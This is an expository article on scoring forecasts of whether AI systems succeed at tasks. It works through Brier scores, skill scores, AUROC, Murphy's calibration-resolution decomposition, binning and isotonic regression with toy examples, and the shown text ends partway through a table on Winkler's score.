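# Using the Brier score to compare capability models with average success rates as predictors of AI task success

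## What is being predicted, and how does the Brier score grade it?

The Brier score measures how accurate a set of probability forecasts turned out to be. Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* to grade forecasts such as "a 30% chance of rain", and medical statisticians have since adopted it for forecasts of illness and recovery. Researchers who evaluate artificial intelligence use it to grade forecasts of the probability that a particular AI system will succeed at a task it has not yet tried.

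They want such forecasts because the usual summary of an AI system, its average score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), is a poor guide to any single task. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two self-driving systems. One always spots pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. The other fails less often overall, but at random. The first is safer because its operators know when a human needs to step in.

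The simplest forecast is the system's average success rate. If the system has solved 60% of earlier tasks, the forecast gives it a 60% chance of solving the next one, whatever that task is. A capability model instead estimates what the system can do, compares that with what the new task requires, and turns the comparison into a probability. This should work better, but the model has many parts and its designers may have got any of them wrong, so its forecasts need to be tested on tasks that weren't used to build it.

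### Instances, outcomes and held-out tasks

The unit of prediction is a task instance, meaning one concrete task for one system: a particular maze with the reward in a particular corner, say, or a particular exam question. The outcome is 1 if the system succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose that an agent in a simulated arena, whose job is to reach a reward, has produced these results (the numbers are invented):

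| Instance | Category | Distance to reward | Reward in view? | Outcome | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open arena | 5 m | yes | 1 | fitting |
| 2 | open arena | 30 m | yes | 1 | fitting |
| 3 | maze | 28 m | yes | 1 | fitting |
| 4 | maze | 25 m | no | 0 | fitting |
| 5 | open arena | 20 m | no | 0 | fitting |
| 6 | maze | 8 m | yes | 1 | held out |
| 7 | open arena | 15 m | no | 0 | held out |
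| 8 | maze | 12 m | no | 1 | held out |

The first five rows are for fitting, which means working out the numbers the predictor needs. The last three are held-out instances. For each of these, the predictor receives the features (category, distance, visibility) without the outcome and must return a probability of success. We keep the two sets separate because a flexible enough predictor can reproduce every outcome in its fitting data by memorising the rows, which is no evidence that it will do well on a new one.

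Each instance *i* has features *xᵢ* and an outcome *yᵢ*, and the predictor turns *xᵢ* into a probability *pᵢ*. Pacchiardi and colleagues use this setup for large language models, where an instance is a prompt. They also require the predictor to forecast the result without seeing the language model's answer.

The ideal value of *pᵢ* is the true probability of success, *qᵢ*. Many AI systems can succeed on one attempt at an instance and fail on the next, and for them *qᵢ* is the success rate over many attempts at that instance. For a system that always does the same thing, it makes more sense to interpret *qᵢ* as the success rate among instances with the same features. Either way, nobody observes *qᵢ* directly. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) makes the same point about patients, since each is unique and the doctor only sees whether the illness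 occurred. One forecast of 0.7 followed by one failure therefore shows very little about the quality of the forecast, so grading has to be done over many forecasts.

### Four kinds of predictor

The simplest predictor is the aggregate prediction. The agent succeeded on three of the five fitting instances, so instances 6, 7 and 8 all get 0.6.

A slightly better informed predictor uses the agent's average success rate in each task category. The agent succeeded on two of three open arenas and one of two mazes, so instance 7, an open arena, gets 0.67 and the two new mazes get 0.5. These predictions were backwards, because the agent failed in the arena and solved both mazes. Five rows are far too few to judge the method, but the example shows its weakness: a category average helps only if the categories line up with whatever makes a task hard for this system. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023)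 raise this objection to category scores in general in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*. They argue that the conclusions depend heavily on how someone sorted the instances, and that the averages predict poorly both within and across categories.

The next predictor is an unstructured statistical model, which can use any pattern in the feature columns that separates successes from failures. In the fitting rows, "reward in view" does so perfectly, so the model would give instance 6 a high probability of success and instances 7 and 8 low ones. Its designer does not have to specify what abilities the agent has, or which feature calls on which ability. The baseline predictors of Pacchiardi and colleagues are of this kind. They convert the text of each question into a list of numbers and feed the list to a standard method such as logistic regression, which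 learns a weight for each number. "Assessor" is the general name in this literature for a separate predictor trained to estimate the probability that a given system succeeds on a given instance.

A capability model also uses the features, but it combines them with a theory of what the task requires. In the example, the agent reached visible rewards at 28 and 30 metres, so distance is unlikely to explain its failures at 20 and 25. A more likely cause is a lack of object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight. Burden and colleagues call this kind of inference "triangulation" and do it with a measurement layout, a network that links task features to one system's abilities, biases and noise.

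On these eight rows, the unstructured model and the capability model make much the same forecasts, and both miss the success on instance 8. Both also have a good chance of beating the aggregate prediction on a larger test set, because they use whether the reward is in view and the aggregate prediction does not. Unlike the average, a capability model uses information about the instance and organises it around abilities and demands. Beating the average therefore cannot by itself show that organising the information this way improves the predictions. To test that, one has to compare the capability model with an unstructured model that has the same features, fitting instances and held-out instances.

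Better forecasts aren't the only point of a capability model, though. It also gives a reason for each failure, which a developer may want even if its forecasts are no better than an unstructured model's.

A more structured model isn't necessarily more accurate. Burden and colleagues tested their method on simulated agents, one of which had sound object permanence in tasks with cups but passed only 10% of the other object-permanence tasks. The capability model had no feature for the type of task, so it wrongly inferred from the failures that the agent lacked object permanence in general. Average success rates for each task type would have shown the difference.

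### The Brier score and honest probabilities

For *n* held-out instances the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

BS = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the system succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1, which a predictor gets only if it is completely certain and wrong on every instance.

Older sources sometimes give Brier scores twice as large, because Brier's formula adds up the squared differences for every possible outcome. A forecast of 0.9 for rain is also scored on its implied 0.1 for no rain. With two outcomes, these errors are always equal in size, so the total doubles and ranges from 0 to 2. Brier's example of ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 in his version, which is 0.095 in the version now standard for yes-or-no outcomes.

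Brier's reason for wanting a new score was that forecasters play the system. If the grading scheme favours some answer other than what the forecaster believes, a sensible forecaster will give that answer. The Brier score removes the temptation, and the proof takes a few lines. Let the true probability of success be *q* and the stated probability *p*. With probability *q* the system succeeds and the cost is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it fails and the cost is p². The expected score is therefore

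q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last step adds and subtracts q². Only the first term, (p − q)², depends on the forecast. It is zero when p = q and positive for every other p, so only stating the true probability gives the lowest expected score. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines the term for forecasts of any kind. It uses scores where higher is better, which reverses the signs but not the substance.

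Squaring the differences is essential because, as Kolassa points out in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, absolute differences would reward forecasts of 0 and 1. If a task has a true success probability of 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 receives an average absolute penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a forecast of 1 receives only 0.30. Brier wrote that a forecaster who predicts only zeros and ones without the skill to back them up "is fooling nobody but himself", and his score does penalize the overconfident forecast more in this example, with an average of 0.30 for the forecast of 1 and 0.21 for the forecast of 0.7.

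Under this formula, a forecast that is off by *e* adds *e*² to the expected score, whatever the true probability. Hoessly notes that this is very little for small errors, since a forecast that misses by 0.1 adds just 0.01. The scores of good predictors will therefore often differ only in the second or third decimal place. A change in the task itself can affect the score far more. If the true probability goes from 0.1 to 0.2, the expected score rises by 0.07 even when the forecasts are perfect both times.

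### Ten held-out tasks

Suppose the agent now attempts ten held-out tasks and succeeds on six, solving four of the five easy tasks and two of the five hard ones. The aggregate prediction is 0.6 for every task, while a capability model predicts 0.9 for each easy task and 0.3 for each hard one.

| Tasks | Outcomes | Squared errors, forecast of 0.6 for all | Squared errors, capability model |
|---|---|---|---|
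| Five easy | 4 successes, 1 failure | 4 × 0.16 + 1 × 0.36 = 1.00 | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 |
| Five hard | 2 successes, 3 failures | 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 | 2 × 0.49 + 3 × 0.09 = 1.25 |
| Brier score | 6 successes, 4 failures | 2.40 / 10 = **0.24** | 2.10 / 10 = **0.21** |

The capability model scores only slightly better than the plain average because its forecasts were too extreme. One failure on an easy task accounts for 0.81 of its total squared error of 2.10. Rounding its forecasts to 1 and 0 would have made three of the ten wrong and raised its Brier score to 0.30, worse than the plain average's.

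With only ten instances, one different outcome could also have reversed the capability model's win. If the agent had failed one more easy task, the capability model would have scored 0.29, worse than the 0.26 for a constant prediction of 0.6.

The example also shows why the choice of baseline matters. A predictor that uses only the agent's past success rates, 80% on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones, would forecast 0.8 and 0.4 and score 0.20. The capability model scores better than the aggregate prediction but worse than this per-category average.

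In this example the past success rate, 0.6, is also the rate on the held-out tasks. In practice the two will differ a little, which worsens the aggregate prediction's score. A constant forecast *c* on a test set with success rate *s* scores s(1 − s) + (c − s)², so a past rate of 0.7 would have raised the score from 0.24 to 0.25. Similarly, Brier pointed out that the best constant forecast of rain is its frequency over the forecast period, which nobody knows beforehand, so the forecaster falls back on the climate record.

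### The skill score

A Brier score of 0.21 means little until one knows what an unskilled forecast would have scored on the same tasks. The skill score makes the comparison explicit:

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the predictor) / (Brier score of the reference forecast)

With the aggregate prediction as the reference, the capability model above has a skill of 1 − 0.21/0.24 = 0.125, meaning it removed an eighth of the reference's error. A perfect predictor has a skill of 1, one no better than the reference has 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. Meteorologists normally use the climate record as the reference, and the aggregate prediction is its closest equivalent for AI systems. The doubling in Brier's original formula cancels in the ratio. His ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on that formula, against 0.42 for a constant forecast of 0.3, which gives a skill of about 0.55 with or without the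 doubling.

Any forecast can serve as the reference for the skill score, including the category average, which scored 0.20. Against that reference, the same capability model has a skill of 1 − 0.21/0.20 = −0.05, meaning it predicted slightly worse than the category average. Interpreting a reported skill score therefore requires knowing which reference the researchers used.

Skill scores help most when the test sets differ. Gneiting and Raftery warn that raw scores are directly comparable only over exactly the same set of cases, because otherwise a good score may just reflect cases that were easier to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with two systems. One has an accuracy of 0.66 and a predictor with a Brier score of 0.132, and the other has an accuracy of 0.5 and a predictor with a Brier score of 0.029. Relative to always predicting each system's average success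 rate, the predictors' skill scores are about 0.4 and 0.88. The second predictor ranks higher on both measures here, but in other cases the rankings could differ.

A skill score is generally not proper, even when the score it is based on is. Suppose a single held-out task has a true success probability of 0.5 and the reference forecast is 0.6. The reference's error is 0.16 if the system succeeds and 0.36 if it fails, so dividing by it gives more weight to errors when the system succeeds. The forecast with the highest expected skill is therefore about 0.69 rather than the true 0.5. Gneiting and Raftery report that for the Brier skill score, the advantage of such hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. This also doesn't affect comparisons between two finished sets of forecasts that use the same reference and test set, because both skill scores then have the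 same denominator and rank the forecasts exactly as the Brier score does.

Language model researchers sometimes report a score related to the skill score, which originated with the statistician Robert Winkler. Pacchiardi and colleagues use it to compare predictors across models of different accuracy. Like the skill score, it equals 0 for a constant forecast at the system's average success rate and 1 for a perfect predictor, but it rescales each instance separately, by a factor that depends on whether the forecast is above or below that average. The two scores are close but not interchangeable. On the ten tasks, Winkler's version is about 0.135 and the skill score is 0.125.

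### Ranking successes above failures: AUROC

The Brier score depends on the forecast probabilities themselves, whereas AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on their order. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil interpreted AUROC for medical images as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient receives a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For task success, it is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half.

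The ten tasks contain six successes and four failures, which makes 24 pairs of one success and one failure. In 12 pairs the success was an easy task and the failure a hard one, so the capability model ranked them correctly. In 2 pairs the success was the hard task, so it ranked them incorrectly. The other 10 pairs are ties, because both tasks had the same forecast. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. The aggregate prediction gets 0.5, as any constant forecast does, because every pair is a tie.

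AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it stays the same if the capability model's forecasts change from 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.99 and 0.90. The Brier score, however, rises from 0.21 to 0.34, much worse than the constant forecast, because the agent failed on three of the five hard tasks that were given a 90% chance of success. A predictor can therefore have a respectable AUROC even if its probabilities are useless. Ranking may be enough for someone who only needs to pick the most promising tasks, but for someone deciding whether a 10% risk of failure is acceptable, calibration (the agreement between stated probabilities and observed success rates) matters just as much.

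### Why a low score may mean very little

A forecast of 0.5 is off by 0.5 whether the system succeeds or fails, and 0.5² is 0.25. Always forecasting 0.5 therefore scores 0.25 on any test set, and a predictor that scores higher has done worse than that.

A forecaster can score well below 0.25 without understanding anything about the tasks, so a score in that range isn't necessarily an achievement. Forecasting the test set's own success rate *s* for every task gives a score of s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when *s* is 0.5 but only 0.09 when *s* is 0.9 or 0.1.

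Real agents' success rates span nearly the whole range. Burden and colleagues analysed 68 entrants to the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents search a simulated arena for rewards. The entrant called Trrrr succeeded on 99% of the instances, ice-play on 4% and Juohmaru on 54%. A constant forecast at each agent's own success rate would score about 0.01 for Trrrr, 0.04 for ice-play and 0.25 for Juohmaru. Ranking predictors by raw score across these agents would therefore mostly rank the agents by how far their success rates are from 50%. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe an extreme version of this problem. If language models were ranked by how well a predictor anticipates their results, a model that always fails would come first because its results are so easy to predict.

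A lopsided record also leaves a capability model little room to improve on the average. For Trrrr, even perfect foresight could improve the Brier score by at most 0.01. For Juohmaru the possible gain is nearly 0.25, though how much of it is achievable depends on the tasks. A predictor that knows each task's true probability of success, but not how each attempt will turn out, beats the average only to the extent that those probabilities differ from task to task. Hoessly ran simulations in which the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a lot of variation. In sets of 1,000 cases, forecasts equal to the true probabilities had a median score of 0.167. The average would score about 0.25, so the best attainable skill is roughly a third. Adding random errors of up to 0.2 to every forecast raised the median score only to 0.179.

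Whether a Brier score is good depends on how often the system succeeds. For a system that succeeds 95% of the time, a score of 0.05 is slightly worse than the 0.0475 from always predicting the average. For a system that succeeds half the time, always predicting the average scores 0.25, so a score of 0.20 is a skill of 0.2. Under conditions like those in Hoessly's simulation, that would be well over half the skill any forecaster could achieve.

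## What do the parts of a Brier score reveal?

A predictor of task success may give probabilities that are too high or too low, such as 0.9 for tasks that the system solves only 80% of the time. It may also fail to distinguish the tasks that the system usually solves from the ones it usually fails. A capability model can make this distinction but may be overconfident, while an average success rate cannot make it at all. The Brier score combines both faults with a third quantity that depends only on how often the system succeeded. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula that separates all three.

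### Deriving the three parts

Put all the instances that received the same forecast into one group. Group *k* contains *nₖ* of the *n* instances, its forecast is *Pₖ*, and the system succeeded on a fraction *sₖ* of it. Each success costs (1 − Pₖ)² and each failure costs Pₖ², so the average cost in the group is

sₖ(1 − Pₖ)² + (1 − sₖ)Pₖ² = (Pₖ − sₖ)² + sₖ(1 − sₖ)

This is the same algebra as in the proof that honest forecasts score best, with the group's observed success rate in place of the true probability. Averaging over the groups, and weighting each by its size, gives

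BS = Σ (nₖ/n)(Pₖ − sₖ)² + Σ (nₖ/n) sₖ(1 − sₖ)

The first sum is the calibration term, which is zero only if the forecast in every group equals that group's success rate. The second sum is the refinement term, the score that would remain if the calibration term were zero.

One more step splits the refinement term. Let *s* be the success rate on the whole test set. The outcomes then have a variance of s(1 − s), some of which lies within the groups and the rest between them:

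s(1 − s) = Σ (nₖ/n) sₖ(1 − sₖ) + Σ (nₖ/n)(sₖ − s)²

The last sum is the resolution, which is large when the groups have very different success rates. Solving for the within-group part and substituting it into the Brier score gives Murphy's formula:

BS = Σ (nₖ/n)(Pₖ − sₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/n)(sₖ − s)² + s(1 − s)

The Brier score equals the calibration term minus the resolution term plus the uncertainty term. The ten held-out tasks from the earlier example form two groups because the capability model used only two forecast values.

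| Group | Forecast | Success rate | (forecast − rate)² | (rate − 0.6)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five easy tasks | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Five hard tasks | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.01** | **0.04** |

The uncertainty term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21, as before.

Murphy's proof was long and partly geometrical. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, showed that the three parts are differences between ordinary Brier scores. The capability model scored 0.21. Replacing each of its forecasts with the success rate of that forecast's group, 0.8 or 0.4, lowers the score to 0.20. The calibration term is the size of that drop, 0.21 − 0.20 = 0.01. A constant forecast of 0.6 scores 0.24, and resolution is the difference between that score and the corrected forecasts' score, 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04.

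Resolution depends on how the forecasts group the tasks and ignores the numbers attached to the groups. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) expresses this by identifying resolution with the variance of the forecasts after recalibration, meaning after each forecast has given way to the success rate of its group. Any predictor that gives one number to the easy tasks and another to the hard ones therefore has a resolution of 0.04 here, however bad the numbers are:

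| Forecast for easy tasks | Forecast for hard tasks | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

The last predictor ranks the tasks backwards, with an AUROC of 0.29, but no other predictor has better resolution. Its forecasts are still informative, since someone who knew they were backwards could relabel them and get a Brier score of 0.20. Relabelling can't help a predictor with no resolution, which needs better information about the tasks.

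### Confusing names

The two-part form, calibration plus refinement, gives 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21 for the ten tasks. It goes back to Frederick Sanders, another meteorologist, in 1963, before Murphy's formula. Both terms measure error, despite their names, so a high calibration term (also called "reliability") means the predictor is unreliable, and a high refinement term means it is crude.

| Term | Other names | Ten tasks | Better when |
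|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration term | reliability, miscalibration | 0.01 | lower |
| Resolution | discrimination | 0.04 | higher |
| Uncertainty term | – | 0.24 | the predictor has no influence on it |
| Refinement term (uncertainty minus resolution) | sharpness | 0.20 | lower |

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) uses "sharpness" for Sanders's second term. Other forecasters use it for how close the forecasts are to 0 and 1, whatever the outcomes, and in that sense a sharper forecast has a higher value. Checking the formula is the safest way to decide which of two published sharpness values is better.

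Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the refinement term as related to AUROC. The two usually improve together, since both reflect how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. But only AUROC depends on the order of the forecasts, so the backwards predictor does badly on AUROC and well on refinement.

### What the average gets right

The aggregate prediction puts every instance into a single group. That group's success rate is the success rate of the whole test set, so the resolution is zero. The calibration term is (c − s)², where *c* is the past success rate and *s* is the success rate on the test set.

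That calibration term is normally tiny if the past instances and the test instances come from the same source. Suppose *m* past instances and *n* test instances are drawn independently at random from a pool of tasks on which the system succeeds with probability *q*. The two success rates then differ only by chance, and the expected calibration term is q(1 − q)(1/m + 1/n). With a 60% success rate, 1,000 past instances and 250 test instances, the expected term is 0.24 × 0.005 = 0.0012.

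The average is therefore a well-calibrated forecast that contains no information about individual tasks. When the past success rate is close to the rate on the tasks being predicted, a capability model scores better than the average only if its resolution is greater than its calibration term. On the ten tasks, the model's resolution was 0.04 and its calibration term was 0.01, so it scored better. A model can score worse either because it can't separate easy tasks from hard ones or because it separates them but exaggerates the difference. The second problem can be fixed by recalibrating the model, which is much easier than finding new features.

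Weather forecasting offers a real example of exaggeration. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) compares forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, on 86 days in the 2016 rainy season. One forecast came from the European weather centre's ensemble, which runs 52 simulations and uses the fraction with rain as the probability. The uncertainty term was 0.244 for every forecast.

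| Forecast | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.266 |
| Reference forecast from the climate record | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.234 |
| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.232 |
| Statistical model fitted to past data | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.206 |

The raw ensemble separated wet days from dry ones better than the climate record did, but its probabilities were so far off that it scored worse than both the climate record (0.266 against 0.234) and a constant forecast at the season's own frequency of rain. The overall scores alone don't show the ensemble's advantage in separating the days. Statistical correction removed most of its calibration error, along with some of its resolution. With 86 days, though, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

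### When the mix of tasks changes

The average is well calibrated only as long as the new tasks resemble the old ones. Suppose that the easy tasks disappear and the agent now faces only hard ones, on which it still succeeds 40% of the time. The aggregate prediction is still 0.6, because it comes from the old record. Its score is now

0.4 × 0.6 + (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28

The capability model predicts 0.3 for every hard task and scores 0.24 + (0.3 − 0.4)² = 0.25. It has lost all its resolution, because it now gives every task the same forecast, as the average does. It still beats the average because its forecast is closer to the actual success rate of 0.4.

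The best constant forecast, 0.4, would have beaten both with a score of 0.24. A forecaster with only the agent's overall record could not have known that number beforehand, but one who had recorded success rates on easy and hard tasks separately could have used the category average, which would have predicted 0.4.

| Test set | Success rate | Old average of 0.6: calibration term | Old average of 0.6: Brier score | Capability model: calibration term | Capability model: resolution | Capability model: Brier score |
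|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Hard only | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Easy only | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.17 |

The capability model leads by 0.03 in every row. The average is always 0.2 away from the success rate for the type of task and the model is always 0.1 away, so the difference is 0.04 − 0.01 for any mix of tasks. The lead is this constant because the example uses round numbers. On the mixed set, the lead appears in the decomposition as better resolution for the model. On the other two sets, it appears as calibration error in the average. A paper that reports better calibration than the average under distribution shift may well be describing the same advantage as a paper that reports better resolution without a shift.

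The average also scores better on easy tasks alone (0.20) than on the mixed set (0.24), even though its forecast is less accurate there. The uncertainty term is lower for easy tasks, and this drop is larger than the added calibration error. A lower Brier score on a new test set therefore doesn't prove that the predictor has stayed accurate.

Distribution shift does not always favour capability models. If the agent had succeeded on 60% of the new hard tasks, the model's forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.33, worse than the 0.24 for the old average of 0.6. Of two constant forecasts, the one closer to the new success rate scores better, so the model's forecast beats the old average only if that rate is below 0.45, the midpoint between them. The model does better if the link it has learned between features and success still holds, at least roughly, on the new tasks, but it may not. When Pacchiardi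 and colleagues trained predictors on the results of one language-model benchmark and tested them on another, the forecasts got worse, especially in calibration.

Shift also makes the choice of reference forecast for the skill score more important. On the hard tasks, the capability model has a skill of 1 − 0.25/0.28 = 0.11 relative to the old average, but 1 − 0.25/0.24 = −0.04 relative to the new one. Siegert argues that the reference should be the forecast people would have used if the predictor had not existed. This favours the old average over the new one, which is available only in hindsight. But if a better forecast was available at the time, such as the category average, that should be the reference instead, and the model's skill on the hard tasks is again −0.04.

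Siegert illustrates how much resolution can depend on the baseline, using forecasts of European summer temperatures and a relative of the Brier score for continuous quantities. The forecasts' resolution was 0.079 kelvin when measured against the long-run climate, but only 0.043 kelvin against a simple forecast based on the previous summer's temperature, which picks up the warming trend.

### Forecasts that never repeat

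The derivation grouped instances with equal forecasts. That works for a model with two forecasts, but a capability model with several continuous features gives nearly every instance its own probability, such as 0.6137 or 0.6142. When every group has only one member, each group's success rate is 0 or 1. The calibration term then equals the Brier score and resolution equals uncertainty, so the decomposition is uninformative.

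The usual solution is to sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and to treat each bin as a group whose forecast is the bin's average. But then the three parts no longer add up to the Brier score, as Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, pointed out in 2008. Forecasts vary within a bin, so two more terms are necessary:

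BS = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty + WBV − WBC

WBV is the average squared difference between each forecast and the mean forecast in its bin. WBC is twice the average product of two differences: the forecast minus its bin's mean forecast, and the outcome minus its bin's success rate. WBC is positive when higher forecasts within a bin tend to go with successes.

If all ten tasks are put into one bin, the mean forecast and the success rate are both 0.6. The calibration term and the resolution are then both zero, which hides the model's overconfidence and its ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones. The three-part formula gives 0.24 instead of the correct score of 0.21. Every forecast is 0.3 away from the mean, so WBV is 0.09. WBC is 0.12, and including both terms gives the correct score, 0.24 + 0.09 − 0.12 = 0.21.

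Stephenson and colleagues found the same effect in 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature in the Pacific. The true Brier score was 0.19, but with few bins the sum of the usual three parts was up to 25% too high. With five bins or fewer, the two extra terms were substantial compared with the calibration and resolution terms.

Researchers disagree about where the extra terms belong. Stephenson and colleagues add them to resolution, arguing that recalibration can't easily remove them. This makes the single bin's resolution 0.03. Siegert's method of subtracting scores puts them in the calibration term instead, which would be 0.21 − 0.24 = −0.03 for the single bin. The term is negative because replacing the model's forecasts with the bin's success rate made them worse. In such a case, Siegert advises leaving the forecasts alone and setting the term to zero. The total is the same under either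 convention, but two papers can report different calibration terms for identical forecasts.

Machine learning papers often report a related quantity, the expected calibration error. It is the average absolute gap between forecast and success rate, again weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) |Pₖ − sₖ|

The expected calibration error for the ten tasks is 0.1, or 0 if they all go into one bin. It is easier to interpret than the calibration term because it is on the same scale as the probabilities. However, it isn't part of the Brier score and doesn't measure resolution. The aggregate prediction will usually have a very low expected calibration error on tasks from the same source, so a low value doesn't show that a predictor can distinguish between tasks.

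### Small test sets exaggerate calibration error

Narrow bins reduce the variation within each bin, but they contain few instances, so their success rates are noisy. Even if a forecast *P* is exactly right, the success rate among *nₖ* instances will differ from it by chance, with an expected squared difference of P(1 − P)/nₖ. The calibration term counts this difference as an error of the predictor.

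On the ten tasks, this effect is larger than the observed calibration error. If the true probabilities of success were 0.9 and 0.3, with five tasks in each group, chance alone would produce an expected calibration term of 0.03, the average of 0.09/5 and 0.21/5. The observed term was only 0.01. So although the forecasts were too extreme for these ten results, the results are no evidence that the model is overconfident in general.

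Resolution can also arise by chance. If the agent had a 60% chance of success on each type of task, the expected resolution with two groups of five would still be 0.024, more than half of the 0.04 observed.

Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, showed that the standard formulas overestimate the calibration term and underestimate uncertainty on average, while the bias in resolution can go either way. They also proved that no decomposition can be free of bias, and proposed one with smaller biases. The corrected estimates vary more from sample to sample, however, as Siegert (2013) discussed in a paper on the sampling error of the three parts. These biases affect only the split into parts, so the total Brier score is still a sound basis for comparing a capability model with an average. The total needs no bins, and on a random sample of test instances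 it is an unbiased estimate of the score on the whole pool.

The bias matters most when someone uses the decomposition to argue that a model would have won after recalibration. Bröcker's *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the usual decomposition is too optimistic about the score that recalibration could achieve. On the ten tasks, changing the forecasts to 0.8 and 0.4 would lower the score to 0.20, but those rates come from the same results used to grade the forecasts. Suppose the true rates really are 0.8 and 0.4, and an evaluator recalibrates the model using five new results of each type. On average, the noise in the estimated rates adds 0.04 to the score on later tasks, for a total of 0.24, whereas the original overconfident forecasts would have scored 0.21. Recalibration is worthwhile only with enough data, and it has to be tested on instances that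 weren't used for it.

### Letting the data choose the bins

The number of bins is usually arbitrary, and it can greatly change the diagram. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted success rates against forecasts for the corrected ensemble at Niamey and got very different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins.

Their alternative is isotonic regression, which assumes only that a higher forecast should never go with a lower success rate. Sort the instances by forecast and begin with each as its own group. Wherever a group has a lower success rate than the one before it, merge the two. Continue until the rates never fall. Take five tasks with these forecasts and outcomes:

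| Forecast | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rate after merging | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The success at 0.4 comes before a failure at 0.5, so the procedure merges those two tasks into a group with a success rate of 0.5. No other tasks need merging. The original forecasts score 0.15, the merged rates score 0.10, and a constant forecast of 0.6 scores 0.24. Siegert's method then gives a calibration term of 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 and a resolution of 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14. Combining these with the constant forecast's score gives the original score, since 0.05 − 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.15.

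With this method, the parts always add up exactly to the Brier score, and neither the calibration term nor resolution can be negative. When the forecasts take only a few values and success rates rise with them, as on the ten tasks, the method gives the same results as Murphy's. In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, isotonic regression estimated the true success rates more accurately than fixed bins at every sample size they tried. It also produces groups that are easy to interpret. At Niamey, it merged all the ensemble's forecasts between 40% and 81% into one group, because it rained on about 48% of those days and the differences among the forecasts had little to do with whether it rained.

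Isotonic regression removes the arbitrary choice of bins but not the noise. In the five-task example, it assigned a success rate of 1 to the top two tasks based on two successes. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore add bands to their diagrams that show how far a perfectly calibrated predictor's results would stray by chance. To build the bands, they assume that the cases are independent or at least interchangeable, which is doubtful when many test instances are small variations on the same task.

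### Comparing systems with different success rates

Raw Brier scores are not comparable across systems with different success rates, because the uncertainty term differs. On the ten tasks, this term is several times larger than the other two parts.

Winkler's *Evaluating Probabilities* traces the problem to symmetry. The Brier score treats a forecast of 0.9 followed by success exactly like a forecast of 0.1 followed by failure, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets the worst expected score on tasks with a 50% chance of success. Winkler's adjustment moves this low point from 0.5 to a base rate *c*, for which Pacchiardi and colleagues use the language model's average success rate. With a forecast *p*, each instance scores

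- [(1 − c)² − (1 − p)²] / β if the system succeeds,
- [c² − p²] / β if it fails,

where β is (1 − c)² if *p* is above *c*, and c² otherwise. Winkler's score is the average over all instances, and higher is better. The numerator is the improvement in squared error over a constant forecast of *c*. The divisor makes sure that a forecast of 1 followed by success, or of 0 followed by failure, always earns exactly 1.

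For the ten tasks *c* is 0.6, so β is 0.16 for the easy tasks and 0.36 for the hard ones.

| Tasks | Total improvement over a forecast of 0.6 | β | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five easy | 4 × 0.15 − 1 × 0.45 = 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
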